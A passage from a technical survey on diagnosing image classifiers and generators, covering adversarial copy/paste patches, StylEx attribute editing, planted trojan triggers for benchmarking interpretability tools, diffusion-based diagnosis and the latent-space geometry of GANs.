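To see what the generator contributed, Casper and colleagues made 200 patches with it and 200 by changing pixels directly, starting both searches from generated pictures. On average, the generator's patches were better at producing the wrong answer, and C′ recognised them more confidently as some particular object. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the second result is unsurprising, because the search had optimised for it. The first result reversed when they printed the ten best patches of each kind and photographed them beside household objects. Average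 confidence in the wrong class was then 0.31 with the generator's patches and 0.47 with the pixel-made ones. The generator's main advantage for diagnosis is therefore that people may be able to describe what they see in its patches, which this comparison did not test.

### From coloured circles to a traffic light

For bees and flies, the search produced patches with coloured circles. Casper and colleagues guessed that a traffic light would have the same effect. When they pasted one into a photograph that the classifier had labelled "bee" with 55% confidence, the label changed to "fly" with 97% confidence.

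The traffic light tests the guess that the coloured circles cause the mistake, because no search had adjusted its pixels to suit the classifier. The search for the synthetic patch followed the classifier's gradient, so a faint pattern inside the circles, which nobody can see, might cause the mistake instead. More synthetic patches with circles would not settle this, since any of them could contain the same pattern. If the classifier had still answered "bee" with the traffic light, the coloured circles would have been a poor explanation.

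The test does not show which property of the traffic light matters. It could be the colours, the round shapes or the dark casing. The traffic light may also have worked partly by covering the bee, which the classifier had recognised with only moderate confidence. Pasting an unrelated object of the same size in the same place would check this.

How the researchers chose their examples also matters. They chose four pairs of classes and tried at most ten natural patches for all but one pair. For each pair, the paper shows the six of 50 photographs on which the patch worked best. If one natural picture in 20 caused the mistake for unrelated reasons, ten attempts would find at least one such picture 40% of the time. Three of the four tests succeeded, including one in which a blue object made the classifier label Indian elephants as African ones. A footnote in the group's follow-up counts the fourth,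 an attempt to make the classifier label traffic lights as flies, as unsuccessful.

Activation maximisation would probably not have led to the same tests. When Casper and colleagues synthesised images for "fly" alone, the images showed only limited signs of traffic lights, and those for African elephants were no bluer than those for Indian ones. Such images show what the classifier associates with flies in general, much of which bees share. The patch search starts from photographs of bees, so it searches for what must be added to them to change the classification.

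Earlier, a person had to interpret the patches and choose the objects to paste. *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) automates both steps with a program called SNAFUE. For each pair of classes, SNAFUE makes ten synthetic patches and compares their features in the classifier with those of 265,457 natural pictures. It selects the 300 most similar pictures, excluding any for which the target class is among the classifier's ten most likely answers. It then pastes each picture into 50 photographs and keeps the ten pictures that most increase the target class's probability.

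The researchers knew of nine successful ImageNet paste tests from earlier papers, and SNAFUE found working patches for all nine, usually with similar objects. They then ran it on 5,000 pairs of classes that the classifier tended to confuse. Of the 50,000 patches it selected, 6.9% caused the intended mistake at least half the time, compared with 10.4% of patches cut from photographs of the target class. Patches of unrelated objects were therefore about two thirds as likely to work. The program seems to have selected and scored the patches on the same 50 photographs, which would make the 6.9% somewhat too high.

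Some results point to biased training data, such as when adding a cat to a photograph of an envelope makes the network classify it as a carton. Others suggest that the network represents different things similarly, such as black-and-white birds and killer whales. The method hardly worked for unrelated classes. Of 1,000 natural patches meant to make the network classify clothing as traffic-related objects, only one succeeded on at least half of the photographs.

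### Changing one attribute at a time

A pasted object can mislead a classifier, but this doesn't show which properties of an ordinary picture led to the classifier's answer. *Explaining in Style* (Lang et al., 2021) introduced StylEx, which changes single attributes of the picture instead. An existing generator may not reproduce the details the classifier relies on. When the researchers trained StyleGAN2 on photographs of retinas without using the classifier, it generated only healthy retinas, so searching its latent space could not have shown what the classifier treats as signs of disease.

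StylEx therefore trains a new generator for each classifier. An encoder E turns a photograph x into a code, and the generator receives this code along with the classifier's output C(x). It has to produce a reconstruction x′ that resembles x. Besides the usual losses, training minimises

$$L_{cls} = D_{KL}\big[C(x')\,\|\,C(x)\big],$$

which is zero when the classifier gives the reconstruction and the original the same probabilities. The generator therefore can't ignore details that affect the classifier.

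After training, a search called AttFind looks for individual style settings that change the classifier's answer. It turns each setting up and down in many images and chooses the one that raises the target class's score most on average. It then removes the images whose scores rose enough and repeats the search on the rest. Suppose setting A raises the scores of four images by 3, 3, 0 and 0, setting B raises them by 2.5, 2.5, 0 and 0, and setting C raises all four by 1. AttFind chooses A first and removes the first two images. It then chooses C, although B had a higher average at the start, because B affects only the two removed images.

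The table shows how often changing up to ten attributes reversed the classifier's decision on 1,000 images. The last column shows how often people recognised an attribute. They saw two animations of one attribute and had to pick which of two further animations showed the same one, so guessing would give 50%.

| Classifier | Reversed, StylEx | Reversed, generator trained without the classifier | Recognised, StylEx |
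|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 83% | 83% | 96% |
| Perceived age | 94% | 93% | 98% |
| Cats or dogs | 25% | 16% | 93% |
| Species of wild cat | 67% | 19% | – |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 91% | 58% | 92% |
| Retinal disease | 100% | 0% | – |

Training with the classifier made almost no difference for faces but a large difference for leaves and retinas, where the signs of disease are small. Attributes that an earlier method selected from an ordinary StyleGAN2 scored 65 to 91% in the recognition test. Other participants described each change in one to four words, and all of them used the word "glasses" for the age classifier's most influential attribute.

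The study shows that people can recognise the attributes and tell them apart, but it did not test whether they could predict the classifier's answer for a new photograph or find a known fault. The classifier loss also rewards any difference that affects the classifier, including patterns too faint for people to notice. If a change looks like added glasses, part of its effect may therefore come from something else. Comparing photographs of the same people with and without glasses would test this, as the traffic light did for the circles.

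Lang and colleagues stress that the attributes explain the classifier, not the true label. People have to decide whether glasses are a legitimate clue to age. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that if altering a picture changes the classifier's answer, this may reveal a shortcut when the altered feature has no causal link to the class. It recommends changing only one concept at a time. To correct the classifier, *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) shows people the original and altered pictures and has them decide whether to use the altered one for retraining. A control condition makes these decisions at random, to check that any improvement comes from the judgements and not just from the additional pictures.

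### Finding faults that researchers had planted

Nobody knows all the associations an ordinary classifier has learned, which makes it impossible to tell how many a method misses. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) therefore planted 12 faults, called trojans, in a ResNet-50 and asked people to identify them from synthesised images. They did this by training the network further on ImageNet with a few of the photographs altered or relabelled, so that each trigger led to a particular wrong answer. The network's ordinary accuracy fell by 2.9 percentage points.

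| Trigger | Example | Photographs affected per trigger | How often the triggers worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small picture pasted in | A smiley makes anything a bullfrog | 1 in 3,000 | 92–98% |
| Style of the whole picture | The look of elephant skin makes anything ice cream | 1 in 3,000 | 82–100% |
| Object already in the scene | A fork makes anything a cicada | 1 in 1,500 | 31–43% |

The study compared nine ways of synthesising images, including activation maximisation without a GAN, patches made from pixels, SNAFUE, and two forms of robust feature-level adversaries. One form changes BigGAN's activations, as in the 2021 work, and the other fine-tunes the generator's weights, so it can produce many patches quickly. For each method, 100 people saw ten images per fault and chose the trigger from eight options. Another 100 saw the images from all nine methods together.

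People chose the right answer at most half the time with any single method, while guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The best methods included SNAFUE, both forms of feature-level adversaries, and one version of activation maximisation that targeted the output unit. Images for hidden units were less helpful than images for the output unit, partly because many showed features unrelated to the trigger. Combining all nine methods gave the best result, but not by a statistically significant margin. No method worked for the style triggers.

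The multiple-choice format inflates the scores. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best result in 2023 was 49%. If everyone who did not recognise a trigger had guessed evenly among the eight options, only about 42% of the answers would have reflected recognition. But people do not guess evenly, and the 2023 paper suggests that some images resembling random noise may have happened to look more like the correct option than the others. People looking for a trigger in practice would also have no list of options that contains the answer.

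The planted faults are also probably easier to find than real ones, because training on trojans tends to create unusually strong associations. But a poor score doesn't show that a method is useless, since 12 faults can't represent every kind of mistake. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) still recommends planted faults for studying interpretability methods, because researchers know the relevant feature and its intended effect.

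In a related test, Casper and colleagues gave photographs that already contained a pasted trigger to 16 methods that make heat maps of the parts important to a classifier's answer. Only one method, which covers parts of the picture and records how the classifier's answer changes, consistently marked the trigger better than a simple edge detector.

In the 2024 competition, an entry called RFLA-Gen2 set a new record on the 12 faults. It fine-tunes BigGAN until the generated patches cause the wrong answer, then compares how the tampered network and a clean one respond. The competition also had four secret triggers (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant), which entrants could look for by any means. RFLA-Gen2 and TextCAVs found all four, while SNAFUE found only the spoon. TextCAVs ranks words by their influence on the classifier and generates no images.

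Both entries that found all four had the considerable advantage of a clean network for comparison, which usually doesn't exist for a classifier that picked up a wrong association in ordinary training. Together, the 2023 study and the competition found methods that worked for all the pasted pictures and objects, but none for the style triggers.

### Newer tests with diffusion models

By 2025 researchers were using text-to-image diffusion models for this kind of diagnosis, often with a language model to interpret the pictures. Carnemolla and colleagues used DEXTER, which searches for the words of a prompt, to write reports on classifiers that separate people in their twenties from those in their fifties. Some were trained on photographs in which one age group was mostly male and the other mostly female. A language model captioned 50 generated images per class and summarised the captions. People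 gave the reports average scores between 3.9 and 4.2 out of 5, but they had been told about the bias beforehand, so the scores don't show whether a reader could have discovered it from the images.

A retraining experiment provides better evidence. One classifier labelled hair as blond or not, but did badly on blond men, who were rare in its training photographs. Carnemolla and colleagues used DEXTER's words to pick out the neglected photographs and trained a new classifier to do well on its worst group. Accuracy on that group rose from 48% to 91%, while average accuracy fell from 95% to 92%. The same training with correct group labels reached 90%, so DEXTER's words were about as useful as the correct labels.

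Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, automated both the guessing and the testing. They built 130 object detectors with known faults, such as one that gives a bird a lower score unless it is on a beach. An agent based on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposes an explanation, then generates and edits images to test it. As a separate check, the system generates pictures of the object with and without the suspected attribute. If the scores don't differ as predicted, the agent revises its explanation and tries again, usually stopping after two to four rounds.

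Like the paste test, this check can refute a guess, but the two sets of generated pictures may differ in more than the suspected attribute. For the stronger faults, a language model given the correct answer rated the agent's explanations above those of three simpler methods about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The agent also examined ordinary models and reported that CLIP recognises teachers partly by the classroom behind them, and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to find pedestrians.

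One can also check such a guess without generating images. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, starts with real texts that contain the suspected cue but belong to another class. If the classifier predicts the associated class more often for these than for texts without the cue, the method then tests altered texts. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) instead switches off the suspected feature inside the network and measures whether the classifier then depends on it less.

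Classifiers with more than one fault are harder to diagnose. Li and colleagues built five detectors that needed two attributes together, such as a wooden bench on a beach, and the agent identified both attributes in four of them. Five other detectors needed only one of two attributes, and the agent found both in only one of these detectors. The researchers think the agent tends to stop once it has found one attribute that explains the scores.

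## What the searches show about generators

If the best code found for a photograph of a church gives the same church without the people in front of it, the search may have stopped too early, or the generator may never have learned to produce people. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) used failed reconstructions to show what a generator cannot produce. They compared large samples of real and generated scenes to find which objects were missing, then reconstructed photographs that contained those objects.

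### Objects missing from generated scenes

Bau and colleagues compared generated images with real ones for three GANs trained on bedroom photographs and several Progressive GANs trained on other scenes. A Progressive GAN starts training with tiny images and adds layers for larger ones as it goes. The researchers used a segmentation network to assign every pixel of 10,000 generated and 10,000 real images to one of 336 object classes, then compared the average number of pixels in each class.

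| Generator | Scenes | Objects with too few pixels |
|---|---|---|
| WGAN-GP | Bedrooms | Beds, curtains, cushions |
| Progressive GAN | Bedrooms | People, cushions, carpets, lamps, several kinds of furniture |
| StyleGAN | Bedrooms | Doors, wardrobes, people |
| Progressive GAN | Churches | People, cars, fences |
| Progressive GAN | Kitchens | Chairs, stove exhausts |
| Progressive GAN | Living rooms | Coffee tables, ottomans |

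To summarise the differences in one number, they calculated

$$\|\mu_g - \mu_t\|^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\big(\Sigma_g + \Sigma_t - 2(\Sigma_g \Sigma_t)^{1/2}\big),$$

where μ_g and μ_t are the average pixel counts in generated and training images, and the covariance matrices Σ_g and Σ_t record how the counts vary together. For bedrooms, the distance was 428.4 for WGAN-GP, 85.2 for Progressive GAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN. Two random samples of real bedrooms differed by 5.6, so sampling error can't account for the gaps.

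Rarity in the training data doesn't fully explain the omissions either. The church generator omitted people, although they are more common in the photographs than some objects it did produce, such as fountains. Bau and colleagues leave the reason open.

Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, made a finer comparison for four diffusion models (Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky). They generated a picture from the caption of each of 10,000 photographs, then used a sparse autoencoder that had learned 32,000 visual concepts to measure how strongly each concept was active in the photographs and in the generated pictures. All four models failed to reproduce the solid white areas of documents and exaggerated the shadows under animals. Concepts that were rare in the photographs tended to show the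 largest discrepancies. Some gaps were specific to one model, such as Kandinsky leaving out pans that the other three produced. Some differences come from the caption and not the model, because a caption may not mention everything in its photograph.

Both studies measure what a model seldom produces. In a sample of 10,000 images, a generator that produces a person once in 100,000 images would look much like one that can't produce people at all. A low pixel count could also mean that the generator produces people so badly that the segmentation network doesn't recognise them.

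### Inverting a photograph layer by layer

Reconstructing photographs of people can help to settle both questions, but only if the search is reliable. An unreliable search could leave a person out of the reconstruction even if the generator can produce one. When Bau and colleagues used gradient descent to search the codes of a 15-layer Progressive GAN, it couldn't recover even images that the generator had produced. Starting from an encoder's prediction helped only slightly.

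They therefore cut the generator after a few early layers, as Pividori and colleagues did with BigGAN, and searched the activations that enter the later part, G_f. G_f can produce everything that the complete generator G can, because it can receive any activations that the early layers produce.

For example, suppose the early part turns a code z into (z, 2z), and the later part turns any pair (a, b) into three pixels, (a, b, 0). For the photograph (3, 5, 4), the best activations are (3, 5), which give (3, 5, 0). The error in the third pixel proves that G can't produce the photograph. G can't produce the first two pixels either, because its second pixel is always twice its first, so a perfect match doesn't show that G can produce what was matched.

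The method has four steps:

1. For each early layer, and for G_f as a whole, train a small network to undo it, using activations from random codes.
2. Chain these networks into one encoder E and fine-tune it.
3. Predict a code z₀ = E(x) for the photograph x and run it through the early layers, adding a correction δ_i after each one. This gives the activations r.
4. Adjust the corrections to minimise

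$$\ell(x, G_f(r)) + \sum_i \|\delta_i\|^2,$$

where ℓ compares pixels and the features of an image classifier.

Bau and colleagues tested the method on 100 generated images, whose codes and activations they knew. The encoder alone predicted the codes poorly, but the resulting fourth-layer activations had a 95.5% correlation with the true ones. The full method recovered activations and pixels with over 99% accuracy. A large error in reconstructing a photograph is therefore unlikely to come from a failed search.

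In the reconstructed church photographs, large human figures and the parallel lines of a fence vanished completely. The generator did not produce blurred or distorted people, so an error by the segmentation network is unlikely to explain the low pixel counts. When Bau and colleagues gave the bedroom generator a photograph of a dining table with a white cloth, the table in the output looked like a bed with a white sheet. The church generator kept the overall shape of some buildings but lost their architectural style. These findings come from example pictures, without a count of how often each object disappears.

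The argument also has a gap, because the penalty on the corrections could make the search omit a person whom G_f can produce. Generated images need only small corrections, since an exact code exists for each of them, but a photograph may need large ones, which the penalty discourages. Repeating the search with a weaker penalty would test whether this happens.

### How much a step changes the image

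Searches are difficult partly because some directions in latent space change the image far more than others. Wang and Ponce (2021), in *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and Its Applications*, measured this with the generator's Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every number in the code. A small step v changes the image by approximately Jv, and the squared size of this change is

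$$\|Jv\|^2 = v^\top (J^\top J)\, v.$$

The matrix JᵀJ is the metric, which converts steps in latent space into distances between images. For example, the two-pixel generator G(z) = (z, 2z) has derivatives 1 and 2, so JᵀJ = 1² + 2² = 5, and a step of 1 in z moves the image a distance of √5.

With more dimensions, the eigenvectors of JᵀJ are perpendicular directions in latent space, and each eigenvalue λ is the image's squared rate of change along its eigenvector. A step of length s along that eigenvector changes the image by s√λ. If λ = 100, a step of 0.1 changes the image by 0.1 × 10 = 1. If λ = 0.0001, the same step changes it by 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001.

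Wang and Ponce calculated this matrix at 100 to 1,000 random codes for each of several GANs. They measured distances between images with LPIPS, so their J also includes the derivatives of the LPIPS feature network. Using pixel errors instead gave very similar matrices. The eigenvalues at a single code typically spanned five to ten orders of magnitude.

The third and fourth columns below give the number of directions needed to reach 99% and 99.9% of the sum of the eigenvalues, and so the same shares of the average squared change that a small random step produces. For the last column, Wang and Ponce took the eigenvectors from one code, measured how fast they changed the image at another, and correlated the logarithms of these rates with the logarithms of the second code's eigenvalues.

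| Generator and latent space | Dimensions | 99% | 99.9% | Similarity between codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeePSim | 4,096 | 297 | 502 | 0.98 |
| BigGAN, noise and class | 256 | 10 | 53 | 0.93 |
| Progressive GAN, faces | 512 | 57 | 167 | 0.93 |
| StyleGAN2, faces, Z | 512 | 7 | 17 | 0.62 |
| StyleGAN2, faces, W | 512 | 153 | 345 | 0.89 |

A few directions therefore account for most of the change, and they are broadly the same at different codes. The agreement is weaker for the strongest directions. The logarithms stop the largest eigenvalues from dominating the comparison, and without them DeePSim's similarity falls from 0.98 to 0.60.

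Random steps hide this unevenness because each one mixes all the eigenvectors. In n dimensions, the variance of the squared rate of change across random directions is only 2/(n + 2) of the variance of the eigenvalues, or less than 1% for BigGAN, where n = 256. Wang and Ponce suggest that this mixing is why StyleGAN2's training penalty, meant to make all directions change the image equally, had a limited effect. StyleGAN2 needs 153 directions to reach 99% in W, not many more than the original StyleGAN's 124.

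They also asked 185 people to look at images before and after a step. About 94% of responses reported a change along the top ten eigenvectors, compared with 49% along the bottom ten, even though the steps along the top ten were five to ten times shorter. For faces, the top directions included head angle, age and sex. But people found changes along random directions outside the top group just as easy to describe, so a large eigenvalue doesn't by itself make a direction easier to interpret.

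These results are a problem for any method that measures distance in latent space. Zhao and colleagues, for example, use such distances to rank classifiers, but moving the same distance can produce a different object or an invisible change, depending on the direction.

### Searching along the metric's directions

Adam's separate step sizes help only if the steep and flat directions line up with the individual numbers in the code. Suppose a code has two numbers, and the eigenvalues 100 and 0.0001 belong to the diagonals (1, 1) and (1, −1). Changing either number alone then changes the image at the same rate, so Adam gives both numbers about the same step size. If the search uses the diagonals as its axes, Adam can take short steps along the first and long steps along the second.

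Because the directions are similar across the space, Wang and Ponce could average the metric over many codes just once and use the eigenvectors of that average as axes for every later search. The table gives the average LPIPS error for 200 to 300 images per row, using the best of four starts. The BigGAN rows use BasinCMA and the others use Adam.

| Generator | Images to reconstruct | Ordinary axes | Metric's axes |
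|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | ImageNet photographs | 0.189 | 0.162 |
| BigGAN | Its own images | 0.195 | 0.144 |
| Progressive GAN | Celebrity photographs | 0.207 | 0.179 |
| Progressive GAN | Its own images | 0.027 | 0.045 |
| StyleGAN | Celebrity photographs | 0.344 | 0.334 |
| StyleGAN | Its own images | 0.060 | 0.055 |

The new axes gave closer matches in every row except Progressive GAN's own images, where the error rose by two thirds. The table reports final errors, not running times, so it does not directly show that the search was faster. Wang and Ponce give more direct evidence of efficiency for CMA-ES. When searching for images that activate a unit, they could reduce DeePSim's 4,096 dimensions to 500 without lowering the activations the search reached.

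Progressive GAN's error is several times higher for photographs than for its own images, which suggests that the photographs lie outside its range. For BigGAN the two errors are about equal, so the search itself could cause most of the error on photographs. Pividori and colleagues had better grounds for attributing errors to BigGAN, because their search recovered BigGAN's own images almost exactly.

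### Curvature

Shao, Kumar and Fletcher (2017) had earlier asked, in *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models*, whether a straight line between two codes gives the shortest path between their images, the one with the least total change. They used variational autoencoders, which train an encoder and a generator together to reproduce images from short, slightly random codes.

Shao and colleagues found that the shortest path on an artificial saddle-shaped surface was about 35% shorter than the path given by a straight line in latent space. For faces and house numbers, the saving was much smaller. Averages of several images also looked similar whether they were computed along the surface or by averaging the codes. Shao and colleagues concluded that the surfaces for faces and house numbers had little curvature. They caution that they tested only one type of network, which was not a GAN,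 and two sets of photographs.

The surface of images can have low curvature even when images change much faster along some latent directions than others. Stretching a flat rubber sheet a thousandfold in one direction, for example, leaves it flat. If the metric JᵀJ were the same at every code, the surface would have no curvature, however unequal the metric's eigenvalues. The similarities Wang and Ponce found between metrics at different codes hint at something similar for GANs, but a correlation isn't affected if the whole metric grows or shrinks from one code to another.

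### Poor images close to good ones

A generator is continuous, so a small enough change to the code changes the pixels only slightly, but the quality of the image can still change a lot. Li, Mo and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Generative Adversarial Networks via Adversarial Learning in Latent Space*, show two pictures of a cat that have similar pixels, but in one the cat is missing an ear. They also found a picture of two bodies sharing one head on the straight line between the codes of two good animal pictures from a StyleGAN2 model.

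Suppose a code is a single number z, and the generator produces faces without glasses below z = −0.05 and with glasses above 0.05. In between, the glasses go gradually from invisible to solid. If the codes follow a standard normal distribution, about 4% of random pictures have the flaw of half-formed glasses. The opacity rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.1, so the derivative is 10 and the metric, its square, is 100. A transition ten times as narrow would reduce the share of flawed pictures to 0.4% and raise the metric to 10,000.

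The generator could also avoid the flaw by never producing glasses. According to *Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018), if real images form separate groups, a continuous generator with a connected latent space must produce some poor images between the groups or leave groups out. This could be one reason for omissions like those in the church scenes, though Bau and colleagues did not test it.

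Poor images should therefore be more common where the metric is large. *Learning disconnected manifolds* (2020) proposes rejecting images generated from codes where the Jacobian's norm is especially large. This norm is the square root of the sum of the metric's eigenvalues. *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* reports that generated cats looked better at codes where a small change had little effect on the picture. The paper suggests that training stretches the regions of latent space that give good images and squeezes those that give bad images into small regions where the picture changes rapidly.

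Li and colleagues tested whether moving the codes could improve a generator's images without changing its weights. Their method, AdvLatGAN-z, repeatedly moves each number in the code by a fixed amount ε in the direction that makes the discriminator rate the image as more realistic:

$$z_{i+1} = z_i - \epsilon \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla \log(1 - D(G(z_i)))\big).$$

On STL-10, a set of small photographs, 20 steps of 0.05 in the latent code reduced the FID of a WGAN-GP from 35.7 to 27.1, and that of another GAN, SNGAN, from 37.1 to 31.9. These changes may not be small, because 20 steps can move a number in the code by 1, a full standard deviation of a standard normal code. A test on church images used 100 steps of 0.002, which could move each number by at most 0.2, and the FID still fell from 12.4 to 10.4. Li and colleagues had first trained the generator in this test with a related method.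 FID compares whole sets of images, so these results don't show how many individual pictures improved or by how much.

Searches can land in poor regions more often than random sampling does. In the example with glasses, only 4% of random codes fall in the gap. But a search might start at z = −0.3 and look for the nearest code at which a classifier detects glasses. If the classifier first detects them when they are half visible, the search ends at z = 0, in the middle of the gap. This may help explain the artefacts that Buzhinsky and colleagues saw in about half of their altered faces.

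A gradient search is also difficult because small changes to z on either side of the gap don't affect the glasses, so the gradient doesn't show where they begin. Inside the gap the gradient is large, and one step can jump across it. A penalty for moving away from the starting code limits how much the picture changes but doesn't keep it realistic. Adding a discriminator term can help, and so can inspecting the images along the path as well as the last one.

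### What a match or a failure implies

Bora and colleagues attributed most of the error on real images to their generator because their search recovered generated images. They state that this assumes the search works equally well on real images, which is plausible but, as with Pividori and colleagues' check, not certain.

Image2StyleGAN reproduced cats and cars with a face generator by searching an enlarged latent space, so a close match in such a space doesn't show that the generator has learned the content. It would be stronger evidence if the match came from a latent code of the kind used in training and nearby codes produced sensible variations of the same object.

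| Result of the search | What it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Close match from a typical code in the original space | The generator can produce the image | How often it does so |
| Close match only in an enlarged space | Some layers can produce it when given unusual inputs | Whether any original code gives it |
| Poor match in the original space, with an untested search | Neither explanation | Whether the generator or the search failed |
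| Poor match in the original space, but the search recovers generated images | The generator probably can't produce the image | Whether photographs are harder to search for |
| Poor match even from the later layers alone, but the search recovers generated images | The complete generator very probably can't produce it | Whether a penalty or a local minimum stopped the search |

The original and enlarged spaces can also give different answers for the same photograph. If a person is missing from the best match in the original space but appears when the search covers only the later layers, it remains unclear whether the generator can produce that person. Bau and colleagues therefore recommend using both searches. The generator can produce an object that appears in the original space, and probably can't produce one that a reliable search fails to reproduce even with the later layers. Neither search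 measures how often the generator produces the object, which was the central issue with PULSE's mostly white faces. Measuring that requires a count over many random images.
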